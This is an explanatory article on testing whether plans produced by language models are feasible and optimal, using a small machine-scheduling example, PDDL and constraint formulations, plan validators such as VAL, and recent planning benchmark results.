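# How to Test Whether Plans Made by Language Models Stay Feasible and Optimal When Conditions Change

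## Plans, solvers and a small scheduling example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out which steps to take, when, and with what resources, to get from the current situation to a goal. Factories use such plans to schedule their machines, and airlines use them to assign crews and aircraft. For decades, specialised search programs have produced these plans. Now a user can also describe the problem in ordinary English to a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and get back something that reads like a plan.

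A plan that reads well may still put two jobs on one machine at the same time. A plan that obeys every rule can waste half a day, or stop working when a machine fails. Testers therefore check separately whether a plan works and how good it is, and repeat both checks when conditions change. Most of the terms used for these checks are older than language models.

### What counts as a plan

A planning problem consists of a starting state, the available actions or decisions, constraints on them, and a goal. Many also have an objective, a quantity to minimize or maximize, such as cost or finishing time.

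Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, define the simplest kind of planning problem as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain, I the initial state and G the goal. The domain consists of facts that can be true or false and actions that change them. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Their example is Blocksworld, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. After the pickup, the arm is holding the block and is no longer empty. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to a state in which G is true. If actions have costs, a plan is optimal when no other plan has a lower total cost.

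People also use the word "plan" for attempts that fail, so successful plans need their own name. A feasible plan, which planning researchers also call "valid", can be carried out, breaks no constraint and reaches the goal. *PlanGenLLMs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of planning with language models, treats executability and correctness as independent properties. A plan may follow every rule of its environment and still miss the goal, or it may list the right high-level steps when no one in that environment can perform them.

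A problem's feasible set is the set of all its feasible plans. The objective ranks only the plans in this set, and the top-ranked plans are optimal. An infeasible plan cannot be optimal, however good its objective value is.

The same definitions apply to scheduling, where the actions are known in advance (every job has to run) and the decisions are where and when to run them. *PLANET*, a survey of planning benchmarks (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), lists scheduling as one of its seven groups of planning tasks. A scheduling problem small enough to check by hand is a convenient way to illustrate the definitions.

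### Three jobs on two machines

A workshop has three jobs to run. J1 takes 4 hours, J2 takes 3 and J3 takes 2. Two identical machines, M1 and M2, are free from hour 0, and each can run one job at a time. Jobs start on whole hours and run without interruption. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. Here are three candidate plans.

| Plan | Machine M1 | Machine M2 | Last job ends | Verdict |
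|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | J1, hours 0–4 | J2, hours 0–3; J3, hours 3–5 | 5 | feasible and optimal |
| Q | J1, hours 0–4; J3, hours 4–6 | J2, hours 0–3 | 6 | feasible, 20% above the optimum |
| R | J1, hours 0–4 | J2, hours 0–3; J3, hours 2–4 | "4" | infeasible |

P is optimal because it finishes at hour 5 and no feasible plan can finish sooner. The jobs add up to 9 hours of work, so two machines need at least 4.5 hours, and every job starts and ends on a whole hour. J2 and J3 can change places, J1 can start at hour 1 instead of hour 0, and the two machines can swap their work. Combining these choices gives eight optimal schedules, including P, so a tester who marks only P as correct would wrongly fail the other seven.

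Plan Q finishes after 6 hours, while the best possible plan finishes after 5. The optimality gap is this difference divided by the best possible finishing time, so Plan Q's gap is (6 − 5) / 5, or 20%.

In plan R, J3 starts on M2 at hour 2 while J2 is still running there. The plan can't be carried out, but on paper it ends at hour 4, earlier than both of the others. We can detect the error from the finish time alone because 4 is below the proven minimum of 4.5. On a problem with hundreds of jobs and no known minimum, we might not be able to detect such an error this way.

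Feasibility and optimality therefore need separate scores. A tester who records only the finishing time ranks R first, and one who records only feasibility cannot tell P from Q. A single mark for "optimal or not" gives Q and R the same result, although Q would delay the workshop by one hour and R would stop its work. Over a whole test set, the feasibility rate is the share of all problems for which the returned plan is feasible, which planning papers call coverage. The joint optimality rate is the share of all problems for which the plan is both feasible and within a stated tolerance of the optimum.

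### Writing the problem down for a solver

A solver is a program that searches for a plan or solution, and some solvers can also prove that a solution is optimal or that none exists. A solver needs a formulation, which is a formal statement of the problem in a language it can read, so the workshop's description in English is not enough. The standard language for planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition, so that competing programs could run on the same problems. They wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain (its facts, the possible actions and what those actions do) and left out all advice on how to search.

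Their example shows how much a plan depends on the physics. A briefcase, a dictionary and a paycheck are at home, and the paycheck is inside the briefcase. The goal is to get the briefcase and the dictionary to the office and leave the paycheck at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything in it. If a planner puts the dictionary in the briefcase and carries it to the office, both steps are legal, but the plan misses the goal because the paycheck goes too. The feasible plan takes the paycheck out first.

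Later versions of PDDL added ways to represent time. According to the International Planning Competition's *PDDL papers*, PDDL 2.1 introduced durative actions, which have a length and can overlap. PDDL 2.2 introduced timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at a fixed moment whatever the plan does. The workshop's 4-hour job needs a durative action, and a machine that goes out of service at a known hour needs a timed initial literal. Even before these additions, Ghallab and colleagues expected few planners to handle the whole language, so a given planner may be unable to use a correct PDDL file.

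The other common route is a constraint program. It has variables, a range of possible values for each, and constraints that the chosen values must satisfy. For the workshop, each job j gets a start hour s(j) between 0 and 9 and a machine m(j), either M1 or M2. Nine hours is a safe upper limit because even a single machine could finish everything by then. The rule that J2 and J3 must not overlap becomes a choice:

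- m(J2) ≠ m(J3), or
- s(J2) + 3 ≤ s(J3), or
- s(J3) + 2 ≤ s(J2).

The other two pairs of jobs need the same kind of rule. The objective is to minimise the largest of s(J1) + 4, s(J2) + 3 and s(J3) + 2. Plan R puts J2 and J3 on M2, with s(J2) = 0 and s(J3) = 2. R is infeasible because the jobs share a machine, J2 doesn't finish before J3 starts (3 ≤ 2 is false), and J3 doesn't finish before J2 starts (4 ≤ 0 is false).

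An integer program states the same problem using only linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers, with no "or". One way to write it is to give every combination of job, machine and starting hour a variable that equals 1 if the job starts then and there and 0 otherwise. The variables for each job must sum to 1, so that it starts exactly once. For each machine and each hour, the variables of all the jobs that would be running then must sum to at most 1. Plan R violates this constraint because its sum for M2 between hours 2 and 3 is 2. Integer-programming solvers accept problems written in this form.

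Google's tutorial *The Job Shop Problem* builds such a constraint program from start to finish for a variant of the workshop problem in which each job passes through several machines in order. It first shows a schedule of length 12 that meets every constraint but is not optimal, then uses a solver to search for a better one. Solver output also distinguishes feasibility from optimality. Google's *Enum Status*, for example, has separate status codes for an optimal solution, a merely feasible one and a problem with no solution.

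A validator takes a finished plan and the rules of the problem and checks whether the plan follows the rules, without any search. For the workshop, it only needs to compare a few start and end times. The check doesn't depend on where the plan came from, so the same validator can check plans from a language model, a solver or a human scheduler.

### What a language model can hand over

A language model asked to schedule the workshop can respond in three ways. It can do the search itself and return a finished plan (J1 on M1 at hour 0, and so on), which a validator can check directly. It can return a formulation, such as a pair of PDDL files, and leave the search to a solver. Or it can write a program, typically in Python, that builds the formulation, calls the solver and prints the answer. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) compares all three on the same problems,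 using PDDL with a planner for the second and code that calls Z3, a general-purpose solver for logical constraints, for the third.

These categories are not always distinct. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tests one set-up in which the model writes a free-form Python program that contains its own search procedure and calls no outside solver. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that generates the PDDL, because a short English description can require a formulation far too long for the model to write out reliably. Amonkar and colleagues also found that some programs looked like formulations but had no constraints or search, only an answer the model had worked out on its own. Changing the job lengths in such a program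 would not change its output.

There are two reasons to have a language model write a formulation and hand it to a solver. A problem's search space grows explosively with its size while its description grows slowly, and a solver can give guarantees that a language model cannot. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys about 80 papers on models that write formulations. These advantages do not always lead to better results. Amonkar and colleagues tested four models, all trained to reason at length before answering, on four sets of problems covering calendar planning, trip planning, meeting planning and a logic puzzle. In 12 of the 16 pairings of model and problem set, the model did better by giving the solution directly.

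Where a tester should look for faults depends on whether the model writes the plan itself or a formulation for a solver to use. A fault in the formulation can produce a wrong plan even if the solver works perfectly. For example, if the model leaves out the overlap rule, the solver will return plan R or something like it, report it as optimal and raise no error. This is a silent failure, and only a check against the original problem will expose it.

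### One machine goes out of service

Suppose the workshop learns that M2 will be out of service from hour 3 to hour 5. A change is any alteration of the problem after someone has made a plan, and a disruption is a change that takes away a resource the plan uses.

Plan P, which was optimal, runs J3 on M2 during exactly those two hours, so it is now infeasible. Plan Q finishes with M2 by hour 3, so it still works as written. Before hour 5, M1 can supply 5 hours of work and M2 only 3, which makes 8 machine-hours for 9 hours of jobs. No feasible plan can end by hour 5, so Q is now optimal because it ends at hour 6, the next whole hour. All eight schedules that used to be optimal are now infeasible. The two optimal schedules are now Q and a version of Q that runs J3 before J1 on M1.

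The tester has to recompute both scores after the change. Reusing the old feasibility result would send the workshop into the outage with plan P. Reusing the old optimum is a less obvious error. Measured against hour 5, Q still has a gap of 20%, so the tester would mark down an optimal plan. The optimum has moved from hour 5 to hour 6, which makes Q's true gap zero.

A model also has to be told whether a job can resume after an outage, or it can only guess. *Two-Machine Flow Shop with a Fixed Non-Availability Interval on the Second Machine* (2026) separates resumable jobs, which pause during an outage and carry on afterwards, from non-resumable ones, which must start again from the beginning. Take a plan with J2 and then J3 on M1, and J1 on M2 from hour 0. If jobs are resumable, J1 runs for three hours, pauses for the outage and finishes at hour 6, which ties with Q. If they are not, J1 restarts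 at hour 5 and finishes at hour 9. The workshop's jobs must run without interruption, so the plan is infeasible as written.

### Where the separate scores came from

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on these abilities separately, using 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks each. OpenAI's Instruct-GPT3 produced a feasible plan for 41 of them and, when the prompt asked for an optimal plan, produced one for 35. In the replanning test, the researchers stopped a plan while the arm was holding a block, moved that block onto another one, and asked for a new plan from there. The model found a feasible new plan in 40 of 600 cases, but the researchers did not check whether those plans were the best still available. Of 50 human volunteers, 39 found a feasible plan, and 35 of those 39 plans were optimal even though nobody had asked for optimal plans.

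A year later, *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) named feasibility, optimality and generalizability as three perspectives on planning. The o1 models were the first that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. The study compared two of them, o1-mini and o1-preview, with the older GPT-4 on six kinds of problem. It also sorted the failures into broken rules, valid steps that don't form a complete plan, and misread goals. The difference between feasibility and optimality was clearest in Grippers, where robots carry objects between rooms. GPT-4 found a feasible plan for 70% of the problems but had an optimality rate of only 20%. o1-mini scored 80% on both, while o1-preview scored 90% for feasibility and 70% for optimality, so the two measures ranked the o1 models differently. With only about ten problems of each kind, a ten-point difference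 is a single problem, so the results are more useful for illustrating how the measures differ than for ranking the models.

Their third perspective, generalizability, differs from a change of conditions, though the two are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues replaced the names of actions and tools with random symbols but kept the logic of the problem, so the correct plan stayed the same. On a tyre-changing task, o1-preview's score fell from 100% to 20%. This is a severe test of whether a model depends on familiar words. The workshop example instead changes the correct plan and keeps the wording. Wang and colleagues left rules and constraints that change during execution for future work.

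The scores from both studies are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, averages about 97% on four problem sets from PlanBench, the successor to the 2023 benchmark, with or without PDDL. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 much harder problems, while the best conventional planner solved 234. But the distinction between feasible and optimal plans still matters. Corrêa and colleagues counted any feasible plan as a solution, and they note that conventional planners still have a decisive lead when the task is to find a shortest plan.

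## Checking whether a plan is feasible

A tester can check whether a plan is feasible by replaying its steps in order from the problem's initial state and checking, before each step, that the rules allow it at that point. A short program can do this, even for a plan with a thousand steps.

### Replaying plan R

The procedure is the same for a machine schedule, a trip or a stack of blocks:

1. Parse the model's output. Find the plan in the surrounding text and turn each line into an action with its objects and times.
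2. Match every name to an action or object in the problem, and check that each object has the right type. (A job can't run on another job.)
3. Set up the initial state and take the actions in order of time.
4. Before each action, check its preconditions and any other constraint. If they hold, update the state.
5. After the last action, check that the goal is true.
6. At the first failure, stop and record the action, the time and the condition that did not hold.

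Plan R parses, and all its names exist. At hour 0 both machines are free, so J1 starts on M1 and J2 starts on M2. At hour 2, J3 needs M2, which J2 will occupy for another hour. The check stops there and records "third action, hour 2, M2 not free". It produces no finishing time for R, so the results don't include the plan's attractive finishing time of 4.

Stopping at the first failure prevents the program from reporting one mistake as several. If it skipped J3 and continued, it would also report a missed goal, because J3 would never have run.

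Some constraints apply to the whole course of a plan, so checking only the final state can't detect a violation. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of such problems. In one of them, an agent has to reach a red ball in a building with several rooms, which takes 4 actions without constraints. The constraints forbid unlocking the green door, require a visit to room 1, and require a purple box to be in room 3 at some point after that visit. With these constraints, the shortest plan takes 14 actions. *LEXICON* converts each constrained problem into an equivalent one without such constraints, so that an ordinary validator can check plans for it.

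Three models failed this problem in different ways. OpenAI's o3 had the agent pick up a box it was not facing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had it put the box down while facing a door instead of an empty space. DeepSeek R1's plan did not meet the requirement to bring the box to room 3. Labeling each plan only "infeasible" would hide these differences, so it helps to also record which condition failed.

### How VAL works and what it reports

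Most planning researchers use an existing validator called VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004, *VAL*) wrote it for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. The competition's page, ICAPS's *Resources*, offers it for checking syntax, types and plan validity. In VAL's terms, a plan that runs to the end without reaching the goal is executable but not valid.

VAL splits each action that takes time into an instantaneous start and an instantaneous end. If a condition must hold throughout the action, VAL also checks it at the points in between. In the workshop, the start of J2 makes M2 busy and the end makes it free again.

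VAL treats everything that happens at one moment as a single event, and the preconditions must hold just before it. In plan P, J2 ends on M2 at hour 3 and J3 starts on M2 at hour 3. Just before hour 3 the machine is still busy, so with this encoding VAL would reject the optimal plan. The constraint program from the previous section only requires J3 to start no earlier than J2 ends, so it accepts the plan. Starting J3 at 3.001 satisfies both checks. A tester should check how the formulation treats back-to-back jobs before blaming a model for such a failure.

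By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose option lists the actions that failed, but Howey and colleagues found that this was also of limited use. For example, the action that starts a large factory machine may have many preconditions and fail only because nobody has switched the machine on. They therefore added repair advice, which lists the facts that would have to change. For plan R, the advice would be that M2 has to be free at hour 2. VAL would not choose between delaying J3 and moving another job, because that choice is itself a planning problem. Some systems send such messages back to the language model for another attempt, so a test of those systems no longer measures the model's first plan.

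### Choices that change the score

Suppose a model returns plan P, except that it assigns J3 to "M3", a machine that does not exist. A strict parser rejects the plan. The LexiCon verifier instead replaces an unrecognised action with the closest legal one, measured by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other). "M3" is one change away from both M1 and M2, so the verdict depends on how the verifier breaks the tie. Choosing M2 restores plan P, which is optimal, but choosing M1 makes J3 overlap with J1, so the plan is infeasible.

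Lenient matching makes sense for testing whether a model can reason about the problem, since a typing error is weak evidence of poor reasoning. A workshop that feeds the plan straight into its machines needs strict matching. Reporting both scores takes almost no extra work, and the difference between them shows how many failures come from names alone.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) applies different rules to models that submit a complete plan and models that act step by step through software tools. An unknown object makes a complete plan malformed. When a model acts step by step, a garbled request only returns an error message, and the model can try again, but an action whose preconditions do not hold ends the attempt at once. The researchers treat these two errors differently because software can reject a garbled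 request harmlessly, while an inapplicable action in the real world could be unsafe or illegal.

Four older models attempted 50 tasks, ten of which had no solution. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when writing complete plans, while the best step-by-step agent solved 40%. The step-by-step setting is in principle no harder, because an agent could read the task, write a full plan and then carry it out. But the agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended because an action's preconditions were not met.

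Some outputs contain no complete plan. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) counts an output as a failure if it reaches the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before it is complete. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reports such cases separately. Two Gemini models ran out of output space on some problems, and OpenAI's o1 sometimes concluded that no solution existed. These cases have to stay in the denominator of the feasibility rate. If a model returns 60 feasible plans, 20 infeasible ones and 20 unfinished answers on 100 problems, its feasibility rate is 60%. Leaving out the unfinished answers would raise the rate to 75%, so a model could score higher by leaving hard problems unfinished.

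Partial credit can change a comparison even more. Goebel and Zips measure "execution fidelity", the share of planned actions that can run. On their 93 problems, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode both had a success rate of 63.4%, but their execution fidelity was 73.4% and 51.1% respectively. Execution fidelity helps show how the failed plans went wrong, but it is misleading as a measure of feasibility because plan R would score two thirds even though nobody can carry it out. Belcamino and colleagues give no partial credit, and the feasibility rate defined here includes none.

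Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues assign each failure on a solvable task to exactly one category: malformed output, unmet precondition, goal not reached, timeout, or a false claim that the task is impossible. Like partial credit, these categories help diagnose failures, but they add nothing to the score.

### Stored answers and language models as judges

A validator checks a plan exactly, but only against the rules it receives. If an overlap rule were missing, VAL could accept an infeasible plan, just as a solver could produce one. A validator also needs a formal statement of the problem, and many benchmarks state their problems only in English. Their makers usually store one correct answer per problem and compare the model's answer with it, either directly or by using another language model.

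Stored answers can be wrong or incomplete. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports faults in Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of calendar, meeting and trip problems. Some calendar problems have several valid solutions but only one stored answer. In the trip problems, the stored answers count a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure, so they lose marks for using a different convention.

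This may have had a large effect on the same paper's trip-planning results. Gemini-3-flash scored 98.4% and GPT-5.4 only 5.3%, although the two models were within a point of each other on meeting planning. A difference in planning ability seems unlikely to explain all of that gap. The counting convention is a more plausible explanation, though the paper documents it for the earlier GPT-5 models and not for GPT-5.4.

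The paper also tested its judge, GPT-5-mini, by having it mark the same results three times, so any difference between markings came from the judge. For GPT-5.4 working alone, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 6.8 percentage points on average across seven problem sets, and by 12 points on meeting planning. When GPT-5.4 worked with a planner and a set of helper agents, the average difference was 3.7 points and the largest was 10.

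These ranges limit which comparisons the data can support. On meeting planning, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3% alone and 81.3% with the planner, a 4-point difference that is well within the judge's own variation. On Depots, a logistics problem from PlanBench, it scored 21.3% alone and 90.0% with the planner, a gap too large for any plausible judging error to explain. GPT-5-mini also judged the plans behind Gemini-3-flash's PlanBench scores of about 97%, mentioned earlier. PlanBench problems have formal definitions, so a validator could have checked those plans exactly.

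Repeating the marking reveals only inconsistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time would look perfectly reliable. A language model that can't solve a problem may also not recognise a wrong solution to it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. When asked whether candidate answers to planning questions were valid, the models were right only 50% of the time on average. A simple classifier that used the models' internal activations was right 66% of the time, so the activations contained some relevant information that the models' answers did not reflect.

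If a problem has no formal statement, a tester can still ask for the plan in a fixed format and write a small program to check it. A language model may be useful for converting free-form answers into that format, provided someone checks a sample of the conversions.

### Errors in the validator itself

*A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) reports several errors in the validator VAL. It crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried, and it sometimes rejected a valid plan containing an action with no preconditions. It could also accept an incorrect plan by confusing two different facts. If an action needed the relation P to hold between objects OA and OB, VAL could treat the requirement as met when P held between O and AOB, because both pairs of names form the string OAOB when joined. Another validator, INVAL, failed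 to finish on some problems with circular type definitions.

They responded by writing a validator and proving it correct. They first defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 in VAL's code, so a person can realistically read it and judge whether it is right. They then wrote a faster version and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan is valid under the definition. On most problem sets it ran about as fast as VAL. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the input files or displays the result, so an error there could still produce a wrong verdict.

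Their validator does not handle actions with durations, so it cannot check plans for the workshop. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) extends the approach to the part of PDDL 2.1 that deals with time. A claim that no plan exists needs another kind of check, because there is no plan to replay. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) presents such a check for problems with timed actions.

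Most testers will use VAL or a checker of their own. A simpler way to test it is to run several validators on the same plans and investigate any disagreements, as Abdulaziz and Lammich did. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) rebuilt the set of possible actions for each of seven domains without reusing their original code, then replayed 1,006 plans known to be correct, all of which passed. This kind of test catches rules that are too strict, but testers also need to include plans known to be wrong, such as R, to catch rules that are too loose.

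### 360 new tasks, checked by VAL

With a sound validator, a tester can compare language models and conventional planners on equal terms. Corrêa and colleagues did this on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, generating 45 new tasks for each domain so that no model could have seen the answers in its training data. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most 5 blocks and a shortest plan of at most 16 steps in PlanBench's standard Blocksworld tasks.

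Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, 11 more than Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner, which solved 234. Gemini 3 Pro solved 233. GPT-5 solved 205, about as many as LAMA (204), a planner that researchers often use as a baseline. DeepSeek R1 solved 157. OpenAI's older models did much worse, with GPT-4.1 solving 20 tasks and GPT-3.5 none.

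| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced | GPT-5 | GPT-5, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
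| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

The totals support the claim that the best language models now rival conventional planners, but they don't establish an overall winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and lost in the other four. Its 11-task lead comes mainly from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times. If either domain were removed, Scorpion Maidu would be ahead. The model also attempted each task only once, so a second run might give a somewhat different total.

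The language models and conventional planners differ much more in the computing resources they need than in their scores. The conventional planners run on one processor core and typically finish within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on one task. Corrêa and colleagues say the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time. A conventional planner is therefore the obvious first choice for a workshop that already has a PDDL file.

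### The same tasks with the names removed

A model might solve a Transport task partly because it knows what "drive" and "truck" mean. To test this, Corrêa and colleagues obfuscated the tasks by replacing every action, object and fact name with a random string, much as Wang and colleagues had done for the o1 models. Obfuscation does not change the results of conventional planners, because they ignore the meaning of names.

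Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 245 to 231 tasks, a loss of about 6%. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 233 to 203, GPT-5 from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek R1 from 157 to 93. GPT-4.1 lost all 20 of its solved tasks. So every model that could plan at all relied somewhat on familiar words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest, relied on them very little.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the obfuscated domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, and never recognised the other four. It could identify Sokoban, for example, from a grid on which something pushes boxes. For the domains it recognised, it could have drawn on strategies from its training data, even though the tasks were new.

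The table allows a rough check on how much this helped. The model's total fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised, and from 141 to 134 in the four it did not. It lost seven tasks in each group, so recognition does not seem to explain the high score. This comparison can't rule out a smaller effect, because the domains also differ in difficulty.

Generating new tasks prevents a model from repeating a memorised answer, and replacing the names shows how much the model relies on the meaning of words. Neither method tests a model on a kind of problem it has never seen. To do that, a tester would have to invent a domain.

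### The dispute over whether language models can plan

Corrêa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found language models unable to plan. The evidence for that view was strong at the time, as Instruct-GPT3 failed more than 90% of the problems in the 2023 Blocksworld tests. GPT-3.5 fits this pattern, scoring zero on the new tasks. Later models did produce feasible plans, so it is no longer correct to say that language models in general cannot produce them.

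Several recent studies nevertheless report severe failures. Belcamino and colleagues trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on PDDL problems and plans from ten domains. On new problems from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but it produced no valid plans for 500 problems from two other domains. It mostly wrote legal actions, but they repeated in loops or did not bring it closer to the goal. When the researchers removed only the time stamps and brackets from the training plans, the model's validity rate in Blocksworld fell from 90% to 4%. The model had evidently learned patterns tied to particular domains and formats. The result does not carry over to frontier models. One of the two unseen domains was a version of Rovers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 Rovers tasks with no example from that domain in its prompt.

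Debnath and colleagues define a problem's structural difficulty as the length of its shortest plan, which renaming cannot alter. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the action and fact names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with all the original names to 40.0% with none of them. The overall fall is substantial, though 40 problems are too few to read much into the differences between neighbouring levels. For this model, difficulty depended on vocabulary as well as structure. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6% on much larger problems, which suggests that stronger models depend less on vocabulary.

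A study by Huang and colleagues may explain the loops that Belcamino and colleagues saw. It analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions and found that two separate abilities best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The first is judging single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The second is judging what can be reached, including which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the judgement of single steps but had little effect on the judgement of reachability. A model with only the first ability would write legal steps that don't reach the goal, and a validator would record "goal not reached" instead of "unmet precondition". The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may have overcome this limit.

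Constraints that apply to a plan's whole course also make planning harder, and the 360 competition tasks had none. In Mantenoglou and colleagues' tests, o3 found an optimal plan for 76% of Blocksworld problems with one such constraint, 30% with three and none with ten. Most of the models failed to find even a feasible plan for most problems with ten constraints. Real schedules usually have many constraints, so a high score on standard planning tasks is weak evidence that a model can produce a feasible schedule.

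A newer model does not always score higher. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, GPT-5.4 working alone averaged about 28% on the four PlanBench problem sets, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. The gap is too large for the judge's inconsistency to explain. It may reflect the settings, such as how long each model reasoned before answering, more than ability. A feasibility rate is therefore hard to interpret without the exact model version, the prompt, the reasoning setting and the output limit.

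## Measuring how far a feasible plan is from the optimum

Once a validator has accepted a plan, the tester can measure the gap between the plan's objective value and the best possible one. For the workshop, simple arithmetic was enough to find the best value, hour 5. Larger problems need a solver, and an error in the solver's value carries over into every gap the tester computes from it.

### How a solver proves a plan optimal

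Many solvers use branch and bound. The solver keeps track of the value of the best feasible plan found so far (the incumbent) and a bound that no feasible plan can beat. It gets the bound by ignoring some of the constraints, since removing constraints can't make the best value worse. It then splits the problem into cases, computes a bound for each and discards every case whose bound is no better than the incumbent's value.

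Suppose the solver starts on the workshop problem with plan Q, which ends at hour 6. If jobs could be split freely between machines, the work would take 4.5 hours, so the first bound is 4.5. The machines are identical, so the solver can put J1 on M1 without losing anything. Three cases remain:

- J2 also runs on M1. That machine then works for at least 7 hours, so the solver discards the case.
- J2 runs on M2 and J3 on M1. M1 works for 6 hours, which only ties with Q.
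- J2 and J3 both run on M2. M2 works for 5 hours, which gives plan P, the new incumbent.

No remaining case can end before hour 5, so the bound rises to 5 and equals the incumbent's end time, which proves that P is optimal. On a large problem, a single bound can rule out millions of plans.

Some PDDL planners can prove that a plan is optimal. Mantenoglou and colleagues use one such planner, SymK, to compute the optimal cost of each LEXICON problem, then compare the length of a model's plan with that cost. Any optimal plan therefore gets full marks, even if its actions differ from those in SymK's plan.

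### When the solver stops early

A solver may reach its time limit before the incumbent's value and the bound meet. Suppose it stops with Q, whose value is 6, as the incumbent and 4.5 as the bound. The optimum then lies between 4.5 and 6. If the tester used 6 as the optimum, Q would have a gap of zero and P a gap of −17%.

Reporting a range is safer. If lower values are better and all values are positive, a plan with value z has a gap between (z − U)/U and (z − L)/L, where U is the incumbent's value and L is the bound. For Q this gives 0% to 33%, which includes the true gap of 20%. Many solvers also print a gap, but they divide by the incumbent's value instead of L. For Q that would be 1.5/6, or 25%, which is less than the maximum possible gap of 33%.

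Benchmarks differ in how they handle problems whose optimum has not been proven. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) discards every problem that the commercial solver Gurobi cannot solve to proven optimality in time. Every reference is therefore a proven optimum, but the test leaves out the problems that are hardest for the solver. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, 2026) uses the best values recorded in established scheduling libraries, and only some of those values are proven optima.

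In *GenePlan*, Murray, Dervovic and colleagues (2026) use the best plan found by any of the methods they compare as the reference. They also ran an optimal planner for 30 minutes per problem, but it solved no problems in three of their eight domains. A plan that matches the reference is as good as the best known plan, but it may not be optimal.

### Tolerances and certificates

Most integer-programming solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they accept small errors. By default, Gurobi stops when the incumbent and the bound differ by less than 0.01%, allows a plan to violate a constraint by up to 0.000001, and accepts an integer variable's value if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number.

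These errors are usually harmless, but large numbers in a formulation can magnify them. Suppose a variable is 1 if a warehouse with a capacity of 1,000,000 units is open and 0 if the warehouse is closed. The solver treats a value of 0.000005 as closed, but that value still allows the warehouse to ship 5 units. Before using a solver's answer as a reference, the tester should round such variables and check the result with the validator.

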